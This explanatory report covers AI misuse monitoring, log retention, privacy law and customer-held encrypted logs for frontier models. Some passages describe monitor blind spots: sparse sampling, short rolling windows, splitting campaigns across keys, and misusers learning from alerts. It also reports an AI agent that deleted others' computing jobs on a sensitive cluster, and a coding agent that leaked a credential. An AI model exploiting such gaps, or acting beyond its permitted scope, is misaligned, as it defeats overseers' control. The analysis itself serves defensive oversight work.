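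In another error, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The blogger's analysis of the risk report puts the number of exchanges at about 133 million. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, but Anthropic had transcripts and could run a newer classifier over them. Apart from deliberate tests, the newer classifier flagged 62 exchanges, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company still concluded that other similar problems were now more likely.

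The same questions remain unanswered when no record exists. The blogger also describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee's agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Developers can keep logs without reviewing them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic noticed the July break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a review, although it had the transcripts all along. Sampling is part of the problem, since one of Anthropic's monitors covered only 0.2% of some internal traffic. At that rate, if an agent misbehaves in ten separately sampled requests, the chance that the monitor checks any of them is about 2%.

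Outsiders also have trouble checking these reviews. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. The questions include which models and what period the review of 141,000 transcripts covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones.

### What a check of single requests still catches

Some misuse is fully visible in one request. Anthropic's figures for January to June 2026 include 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material from hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material, and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Both methods can work on a single upload, and together they account for 99% of the reports in this category. The other 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. But the total counts only what Anthropic found, and grooming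 may be much harder to detect than a known image.

Checks of single requests may also stop much serious hacking. After its own and outside testing, Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. In its September threat report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on models of this class. Effective blocking could explain this, but the two models had been available for only about three months, Mythos 5 was open only to invited users, and the 30-day retention rule was already in force. The finding therefore doesn't show which safeguard was responsible.

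A stricter check on single requests does not solve the problem of weak evidence. In the earlier example, blocking every suspicious request would stop 13% of a misuser's requests and 10% of everyone else's.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a direct comparison of single-request checks and monitoring that uses stored traffic. A provider could make one by taking accounts with confirmed misuse from its stored traffic, running the single-request check on each of their requests separately, and counting how many accounts it would have caught. This would still miss misuse that neither method detects.

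### Sealed consumer services

Most consumer chatbot users do not have ZDR. Axios notes, for example, that OpenAI's controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users.

Some consumer services go further than ZDR by preventing the provider from reading requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, announced in 2025, send encrypted requests to sealed servers similar to the ones Gboard uses. The model processes each request there, and the server does not keep it after answering.

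A check can run next to the model on the sealed server, and the model can refuse requests. But the provider won't know when the check flags something or the model refuses unless the system is designed to send out some information about this. Someone could try hundreds of variations of a prompt without the provider seeing a single refusal. If the model runs on the user's device, the user may also be able to remove the check.

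End-to-end encrypted messaging apps have a similar gap in monitoring, but there the recipient of an abusive message can report it. Somebody who misuses an AI model is usually the only person in the conversation. A victim may come forward later, but the provider will have no record of the conversation to compare with what the victim reports.

There is little public evidence of how much sealed services are misused, and providers cannot measure it by reading conversations. They can still limit the harm by choosing which models to offer this way. A small model that summarises messages is of little use to an attacker, but a sealed service with a highly capable model and internet access would depend almost entirely on checks of single requests to catch misuse.

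## What risks and legal duties come with keeping logs?

When a provider keeps conversations to look for misuse, thieves can steal them, staff can read them and courts can demand them. Few laws require a general chat service to keep conversations for this purpose, and EU law limits how much a provider can justify keeping.

### Two million bait prompts

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services to find out who else was reading them. Its chief research officer published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Each prompt contained bait, such as a web link or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each piece of bait appeared in only one prompt. If anybody used it, Dragos could tell which prompt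 they had read, and which model, route and privacy setting had been used for that prompt.

The bait exposed attackers inside three hosting providers, companies that run AI models for others. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in the largest case, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

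At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. The providers may not have stored these requests, because an attacker can copy a request while the provider is processing it. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the provider's systems.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected customers' prompts. One router, a service that passes requests on to other companies, was sending some of its traffic to that marketplace without telling customers. A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with the first company in such a chain does not bind the others.

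Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They opened about two-thirds of the links in requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection". Opening a link shows that software read the prompt, but not that anyone kept it. Better evidence of storage came 24 days after one prompt was sent, when somebody posted its link in a workplace chat and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

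On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax offered an explanation for similar behaviour on its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from requests forwarded by other companies, saved them in security logs and opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax deleted the saved links and turned the mechanism off on the routes it had identified. It said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders, apart from the opened links. If this explanation is right, monitoring meant to improve security violated a privacy commitment.

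OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers in response to the study. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some withdrawals were precautions and that the study found no breach of the company's own systems. The company plans to run similar tests regularly. These tests can reveal broken promises, but passing them does not prove that a provider kept its promises, because a thief or an employee who reads a prompt without using the bait leaves no trace.

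### What stored logs add to a breach

Zero data retention (ZDR) could not have stopped attackers from copying live requests, but it limits what else they can take. An attacker with access to a provider's systems for one day can copy one day of traffic if the provider stores nothing, or 31 days if the provider keeps 30 days of logs that the attacker can reach. Over four months of access, the difference is proportionally much smaller, at roughly 120 days against 150. Deleting logs therefore helps most when the provider also detects intruders quickly.

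Several providers leaked stored data in 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an AI agent working for the hosting company Together AI put a password-like credential into public code. Somebody used it to download samples of customers' prompts that the company had saved for software testing. Most of the prompts were from four days in June and July. A strict deletion rule for the main logs does not protect conversations that staff copy elsewhere for uses such as testing.

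In November, an intruder at another provider took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The logs of its cloud service also exposed two customers' API keys. Attackers use stolen keys to hide misuse in other people's traffic, so careless logging can enable the misuse that monitoring is meant to detect.

People may not know which companies hold their conversations. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion, an app for notes and documents.

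### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a provider's deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that OpenAI had promised to erase.

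The duty to keep new chats lasted about four and a half months, until 26 September. OpenAI then resumed deleting such chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary business use through the API, so a promise to delete chats later did not protect those users from it. API customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of their conversations to preserve.

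The publishers also asked to search 120 million old conversations, then settled for 20 million, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million with identifying details removed, and it did so in December. These chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so the publishers could have obtained them without that order.

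Removing names may not hide who wrote a chat that mentions a job, a small town and an illness. But removing more detail destroys evidence. The publishers say that OpenAI removed so much from the sample that the court called it unusable.

ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026. They accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege, according to Сизов, that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats and used it to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if the database existed, OpenAI used people's conversations in a way that few users would have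 expected.

### People who expect to be watched

Even if logs never leak, they can do harm by deterring people from asking about sensitive matters. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The longer-term trend also turned downwards. The study concerned a government and an encyclopedia, so it is only indirect evidence about AI companies. Many people use chatbots that store conversations by default, so any effect is more likely to be on what they ask than on whether they use a chatbot at all.

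Some employers already restrict what data their staff may enter into AI models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that Hong Kong's government told its staff in July 2026 not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI platforms. Taiwan's central government has had a similar rule since 2023. These rules protect the data, but they also prevent staff from using outside models for work that involves it.

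### Which laws require logs, and which limit them?

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind a general chat service? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 (EU) | Keep only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, and only for as long as it needs them | Yes, if it offers the service to people in the EU |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (EU) | Record a high-risk system's operation and keep the logs for at least six months | Only when it is part of a high-risk system, and not before December 2027 |
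| Child abuse reporting law (US) | Report known child sexual abuse material and keep the contents of the report for a year | Yes, for US providers |
| Preservation order (US) | Keep the evidence that a court specifies | Only if a court orders it |
| Interim Measures, Article 11 (China) | Do not unlawfully keep records that can identify a user | Yes, if it serves the public in mainland China |

Article 5 of the GDPR does not set a specific time limit for keeping personal data. The provider has to choose a retention period and be able to show why its purpose requires that long. It also may not collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one, so keeping chats to detect misuse does not automatically allow a company to train on them. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

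The provider also needs a legal basis for keeping the data. For safety monitoring, the most likely one is "legitimate interests", which has three conditions. The provider must have a genuine interest, such as preventing fraud or attacks. It must need the data to pursue that interest, so it has to consider whether a misuse score or connection records would be enough. The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the provider's interest.

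Logging sensitive data is harder to justify. When someone asks a chatbot about their HIV test, the log contains health data, and a provider cannot use legitimate interests to get around the GDPR's ban on processing such data. Article 4a of the AI Act covers bias testing but not misuse monitoring, so a provider that relied on the public interest would need a basis in another EU or national law.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

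A chatbot for general questions is not high-risk just because someone could misuse it. An employer that builds one into a system for ranking job applicants would normally come under the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents, but that duty sets no retention period for conversations.

Even for high-risk systems, a log of events need not be a full transcript. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. This list does not include the faces of people who walked past without a match.

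US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. Since 2024, they have had to preserve the contents of each report for one year instead of 90 days. Providers do not have to search for this material, but they must report any they find by scanning uploads.

ZDR therefore has an exception. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review and report, even when the customer has ZDR. The exception covers the flagged images and does not give staff a general right to read a customer's conversations.

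### Where the duties collide

The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they might seem to. A duty under EU law to keep certain logs is a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping them, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where EU data protection law provides otherwise. The employer in the example can record which version of the model ranked each applicant, what score it gave and who reviewed the result. It may also need parts of the application to investigate a complaint, but it can store them separately and let fewer people see them.

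A US preservation order can require a company to keep a chat that a European user has asked it to erase. The company cannot then rely on the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, because that covers only obligations under EU or member state law. Another exception allows it to keep data needed for legal claims, but relying on this would be easier to defend for a sample of relevant chats than for every deleted chat on a service.

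A company can normally delete logs after a short period to protect privacy. But once it expects a lawsuit in the US, it has to keep relevant evidence, and it may face sanctions if it continues to delete logs on schedule. A company is therefore safer if it decides what not to collect before any dispute begins.

No general law in the EU or US requires a chat service to store all its conversations to look for misuse. A provider that chooses to do so can reduce the conflict with privacy by deleting most of them quickly. For example, a service that handles a million conversations a day could keep them all for 30 days and keep the 0.1% that its monitors flag for a year. It would then hold about 30 million conversations at any time, compared with 365 million if it kept everything for a year. The provider can also let staff open only flagged conversations, record each time they do so, and prohibit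 other uses of the logs.

Purpose limits and access rules restrain the provider and its staff, but a thief can ignore them and a court may override them. If the provider holds the decryption keys, a thief or a court can still obtain the 30 million conversations.

Regulators have given little specific guidance on how long to keep logs. In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended keeping logs of who accessed personal data, and what they did with it, for six months to a year in most cases. These security logs reveal far less than conversations do, so the recommendation does not justify keeping chats for that long. No EU regulator appears to have set a standard period for AI conversations kept to detect misuse, so providers have to justify their own.

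## Can misuse be detected in data that the provider's staff cannot read?

Software can search conversations for misuse without anyone at the provider reading them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that do this with logs kept in the customer's own storage or under the customer's encryption keys. Such a system helps most when a thief is using an honest company's account, because the company wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. Neither provider appears to have published how much misuse its system finds.

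### What zero data retention promises

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's software still has to read a request to answer it, and usually checks it for misuse at the same time. ZDR limits what happens to the data afterwards. OpenAI, for example, promises that it will not store API customers' prompts or responses, that its staff cannot review them, and that it will not train models on business customers' data unless they opt in.

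Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the Claude chat apps and most features that need stored data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, code execution data for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It warns ZDR customers not to rely on its API to block these features, so a programmer can use one without noticing that ZDR doesn't cover it. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

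### The dispute over the most capable models

Anthropic's 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June 2026. A company with ZDR could accept retention in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep ZDR for older models everywhere else. Anthropic has since applied the rule to each new version of the two models. The latest versions listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models* are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November.

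CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a provider keep personal data for as long as a justified purpose requires. Contracts may have been the bigger obstacle, as Anthropic later acknowledged that a company that lets another vendor store its data has to notify its own customers and update its agreements with them.

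Retention also creates a problem for organisations that test AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, keeps some of the puzzles in its reasoning test secret, because a model that had already seen them could score well without reasoning. A provider that logged a test run would have a copy of the puzzles.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to try the system.

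Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable, but not Mythos, with ZDR for internal business applications. During that time, Anthropic could not search those customers' past conversations for the patterns it had introduced the 30-day rule to find.

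The option to store conversations on the customer's side became available in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported it on 23 November, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta of EFS a day later.

The customers that Anthropic quoted were enthusiastic. Wells Fargo welcomed keeping its logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. An engineer at Cisco told Pogorelec that this balance was critical for security-sensitive organisations to adopt advanced AI more widely. Companies that helped design a product or appear in its launch publicity are likely to favour it. Their comments are good evidence that customers wanted control of the data, but they do not show that the monitoring works.

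### One stolen key under three designs

Suppose a thief steals an insurance company's API key. Over ten days, the thief uses separate conversations to map another firm's network, write a remote-access tool and check whether security software would notice it. An automated monitor connects the conversations and flags them. What happens next depends on the design:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS, with all options on |
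|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that supplies Claude | On the insurer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the insurer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The insurer | The insurer |
| What reads the text? | Automated systems, then approved reviewers | Automated systems | Automated systems |
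| What do the provider's staff learn? | What the flagged conversations contain | The type and severity of the alert | Nothing from the text itself |
| Who investigates? | Anthropic | The insurer, although OpenAI decides on enforcement | The insurer |
| Who can appeal? | No special process announced | The insurer, by sharing evidence with OpenAI | No special process announced |

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can confirm the attack by reading the conversations. Anthropic limits this access to a small group of reviewers and records each use in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The insurer does not have to do anything, but it must trust Anthropic with ten days of its own staff's conversations as well as the thief's.

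With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI might learn only that the insurer's account has a severe alert for hacking. OpenAI can act on that alert but cannot read the conversations to check it. The insurer receives a more detailed alert and can look up the text in its own records.

EFS sends the insurer a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, the insurer's security team can collect it from the company's cloud storage or feed it into the software they use to track other security alerts. They can then find the conversations, recognise that no employee wrote them and cancel the key. If the insurer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and the data stays within that company's systems.

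Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so a company that chooses only the storage option may not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Customers on EFS's version of ZDR cannot submit new batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agents. If they use their own key with the most capable models, they also lose a feature that makes Claude's answers follow a fixed format.

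In both systems, "zero retention" now means that the provider's staff have no readable copy. A copy still exists, and thieves could steal it from the insurer or a court could order the insurer to hand it over.

### What the companies have not explained

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September but does not appear to have published one by early December. Anthropic has a paper on its earlier design, which JetStream's *AI Advisory* identifies as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. That paper covers conversations that Anthropic holds, so it cannot show how well EFS works when customers hold them.

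Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Anthropic says that EFS analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but not how long the window is. A monitor with a seven-day window, for example, could not connect the beginning and end of the thief's ten-day campaign. OpenAI does not list the types of alert that its staff can receive.

Anthropic's rule on flagged conversations is also unclear. Its documentation allows it to keep them for up to two years, regardless of the customer's arrangement. But Pogorelec reports that under EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after transferring the text to the customer's storage. Perhaps the two-year exception applies only to requests that the immediate checks flag before the transfer. A customer with confidential data would want that limit confirmed in its contract.

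### How customer-managed keys work

A provider can store a conversation that it cannot read without the customer's permission. The provider's software encrypts the conversation with a new random key, called a data key. The customer's key service then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves that service, and the provider stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted conversation. To read the conversation later, the provider's software must send a request to the customer's service to decrypt the data key. The customer can record each request and refuse any of them.

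Encryption protects the stored conversation from someone who steals the provider's disks. But the monitor can only look for misuse in readable text, so the customer has to keep unlocking data keys for it. While the monitor is running, a person with enough control over the server might copy the text from its memory. The customer can prevent this by withdrawing its master key, but that also stops the monitoring.

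### Proving which program reads the data

Confidential computing is a way to protect text while software is using it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, like the ones Google uses for Gboard. A technique called remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there before releasing a key:

1. The server loads the monitoring program into a part of its memory that the processor encrypts.
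2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
4. If they match, the key service sends the data key in a form that only the protected program can open.
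5. The program reads the conversations and sends out an alert if it finds misuse.

Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to check that the program does what the provider claims. The provider may not want to publish its misuse detector, because attackers could study it. One solution is to publish only the code around the detector and have that code restrict what can leave the server. If an alert has one of 16 types and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most 6 bits of information. A page of text contains thousands of bits, so one alert could not reveal a whole conversation.

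Six bits can still reveal sensitive information. A provider could secretly train its detector to send a certain alert whenever a customer mentions a merger. Outside reviewers would have to test the detector as well as the code around it, and repeat the tests after every update. Weekly updates would require 52 reviews a year. Customers who approve each update automatically would again have to trust the provider.

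The hardware's protection can fail too. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from trusted execution environments by attaching equipment to a server's memory. A cloud company physically controls its servers, so customers have to trust it not to do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention confidential computing or remote attestation in their announcements of the two systems. OpenAI is at least studying them. Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Unless the companies use attestation or something similar, customers have only the companies' word, and perhaps an auditor's, that staff cannot read the text during monitoring.

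### Summaries of many conversations

A provider can also study misuse through summaries of conversations. Anthropic's Clio system uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio removes groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic says that its employees do not see the raw conversations, and that Clio does not analyse the behaviour of any individual or customer.

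In a 2024 paper, Anthropic tested its Clio system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known in advance. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people commonly use a model for, but the 94% figure doesn't measure how often Clio detects misuse. If one in 10,000 conversations belonged to a hacking campaign, a summary could omit the whole campaign and still be 99.99% accurate about the mix of topics.

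The minimum group size creates the same problem for rare misuse that differential privacy creates for small groups. If Clio showed only topics from at least 100 accounts, a campaign using 20 accounts would not appear as a separate group. Lowering the limit to 20 would reveal the campaign, but also sensitive topics that only 20 innocent customers had discussed. Clio is therefore better suited to spotting new, widespread kinds of misuse, which the provider can then train a monitor to find in individual accounts.

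### When the customer is the misuser

EFS sends its alerts to the customer, so criminals who set up a company and obtain EFS will receive the alerts about their own attacks. They could ignore the alerts or use them to learn what the monitor detects. A dishonest employee is less of a problem because the employer has good reason to investigate, unless that employee handles the alerts.

Anthropic has other safeguards besides EFS. It still checks each request on arrival, and only eligible organisations can use EFS. It also says that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement, which it may withdraw in response to misuse. These measures should keep out many criminals, but they do not replace monitoring across requests. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether it also receives the alerts, or what it does if a customer ignores them.

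OpenAI's design handles this case better. OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert, so it can suspend a dishonest customer without that customer's help, but it would have to do so without reading the evidence.

A dishonest customer could also delete or edit the stored conversations before the monitor reads them. A provider can detect this by keeping a short fingerprint in place of the text. Let rᵢ be the i-th encrypted record and H a function that turns any input into a 32-byte fingerprint. The provider calculates

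$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

and keeps only the latest value. If the customer changes record 40, then h₄₀ and every fingerprint after it will no longer match. The provider could then refuse further requests until the customer explained the discrepancy. This reveals tampering but does not recover the lost text. Neither company mentions such a check in its announcement.

### A campaign that spans several customers

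Criminals can spread an attack over keys stolen from several companies. Suppose they use keys from four companies, and the evidence in each company's records favours misuse by 4 to 1. A monitor that judges each company separately and acts only at 100 to 1 would flag none of them. If it could combine the independent evidence from all four, the ratio would be 4⁴, or 256 to 1.

To combine the evidence, the monitor has to link the four sets of requests. A shared network address or an unusual phrase in the prompts might show that they are related, but some information has to leave each company's storage first. The provider could collect a risk score and a scrambled address from each company, without any text, but it would still learn something about every customer, including the many whose traffic is innocent.

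Both companies say they want to catch this kind of misuse. OpenAI lists attackers who coordinate across accounts among the risks that call for Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic says that data must be "correlated across time and accounts". But several accounts may belong to one customer, and neither company explains in its announcement whether its monitor can compare records held by different customers. The problem is harder when Amazon and Google each run the monitoring on their own platforms. If the criminals used two keys on each platform, Amazon and Google would each see a ratio of only 16 to 1.

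### When the alarm is false

In an earlier example, a monitor wrongly flagged 10,000 of a million users while looking for 100 misusers. A company with 10,000 of those users would receive about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. At 20 minutes each, its staff would need about 34 hours to check them all. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff for these checks. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that OpenAI's system also moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it.

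A large bank may prefer to have its own staff review flagged conversations, though a 20-person firm may have nobody who can do this job. Anthropic reports that many regulated customers wanted this arrangement because strict rules govern who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information. In-house reviewers also know their company's work, so they can quickly tell an authorised security test from an attack.

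Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would see the same 101 alerts without any text. If 30 of them had the same type and severity as the real one, OpenAI could not tell which to act on. OpenAI says customers can appeal by sharing relevant conversations. This will work for many businesses, but a law firm may have no right to share a client's documents, so it might have to choose between losing access to the model and breaching the client's confidentiality. An independent reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could help, although OpenAI's announcement does not propose one.

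### How an auditor could count missed cases

Customers can report how many alerts turned out to be real, but somebody has to examine conversations that the monitor did not flag to find out how much misuse it missed. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse and the monitor catches 80% of these. About one unflagged conversation in 50,000 would then be a missed case, so an auditor would have to read a random sample of about 500,000 to expect to find ten. If customers hold the logs, the auditor would also need permission from every customer in the sample.

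Planted attacks are a cheaper way to test the monitor. The auditor opens an account with the same privacy settings as a real customer's and runs invented misuse campaigns through it. If the monitor catches all 300 of 300 campaigns, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of campaigns like those. The result does not cover methods the auditor did not think of, which are the ones most likely to escape the monitor.

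Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are starting to work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. If OpenAI's own staff cannot read ZDR conversations, the assessors presumably cannot either, but they could still run planted attacks and inspect the monitoring code.

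An auditor could also measure how much misuse a detector misses on real traffic by running a second, stronger detector in the same protected environment. The environment would release only the number of conversations that the second detector flagged and the first did not, with a little noise added to protect individual customers. Each customer could then check a few of its own flagged conversations and report how many involved real misuse. Customers who were not misusing the model would have little reason to lie, but the auditor could not rely on reports from those who were.

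## How should a lab decide when safeguards conflict?

A lab should first find out whether it can strengthen one safeguard without weakening another. If it can't, somebody has to decide who bears the loss, and reasonable people using different rules will choose differently.

Take an invented case. A lab has trained three versions of a model that diagnoses a disease from scans, and has measured how often each version is right for two groups of patients:

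| Version | Group A | Group B | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy (DP) | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| ε = 8 | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| ε = 1 | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

### Conflicts that better engineering can remove

Suppose the lab had also trained a version at ε = 8 with settings copied from the ordinary model, and it scored 87% for group A and 75% for group B. Nobody would have a reason to choose it, because the ε = 8 version in the table is equally private and more accurate for both groups. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other available option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto-efficient options form the Pareto frontier. All three versions in the table are on it, because the more accurate a version is, the less private it is.

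If a lab can improve one safeguard without weakening the others, it has an engineering problem and doesn't yet have to choose between them. Tuning the private Compas model, for example, restored most of its accuracy at the same ε and narrowed the accuracy gap. But tuning also widened the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, so if the lab also aims for demographic parity, the tuned model is not better on every measure. The lab therefore has to decide which measures count before it can dismiss any option as plainly worse.

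A measured frontier also covers only the methods people have tried. With public pretraining or more scans from group B, a model might score 82% for that group at ε = 1. In a few situations, such as when a group has only a handful of records and ε is very small, researchers have proved that no method can do much better. In all other cases, a remaining conflict shows only that the known remedies have failed so far.

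One shortcut is to pick the "knee" of the frontier, where further improvement on one measure starts to require much larger losses on another. In the invented case, group B loses 4 points when the lab goes from no DP to ε = 8, and another 14 when it goes on to ε = 1, so the knee seems to be at ε = 8. But the knee can move if the lab changes the scale on the axes, for instance by plotting an attacker's chance of guessing correctly instead of ε. Finding the knee also doesn't establish whether 84% is good enough for a patient.

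### Finding the side effects

A lab can't place its options on a frontier until it knows which safeguards affect each other. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed research on the side effects of common defences. The table gives some of their findings:

| Defence | Purpose | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| DP | Hide whether a record was in the training data | Larger accuracy gaps, usually easier adversarial examples, mixed results on poisoning |
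| Adversarial training | Resist altered inputs | Easier membership inference, larger accuracy gaps between classes |
| Removing outliers | Remove poisoned records | Worse treatment of minorities, more exposure for some of the remaining records |
| Group fairness constraints | Treat groups alike | Easier membership inference, easier adversarial examples |
| Explanations of predictions | Help people to spot bias | Easier membership inference and reconstruction of training data |

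Model explanations, like privacy protections, can weaken other safeguards. They can help an auditor, but Ferry and colleagues report that they leak more information about minority groups, partly because explanations are more likely to include unusual records.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan think that most of these effects come from overfitting and memorisation, and they use this idea to predict effects that nobody has tested. To make a prediction, a researcher looks for a factor that is relevant to both the defence and the risk. For example, DP tends to leave training records closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier to turn into adversarial examples, so DP should make those attacks easier. The predictions matched most published results, but they give only the direction of an effect, and Bu and Zhang's robust private models show that the settings can reverse it.

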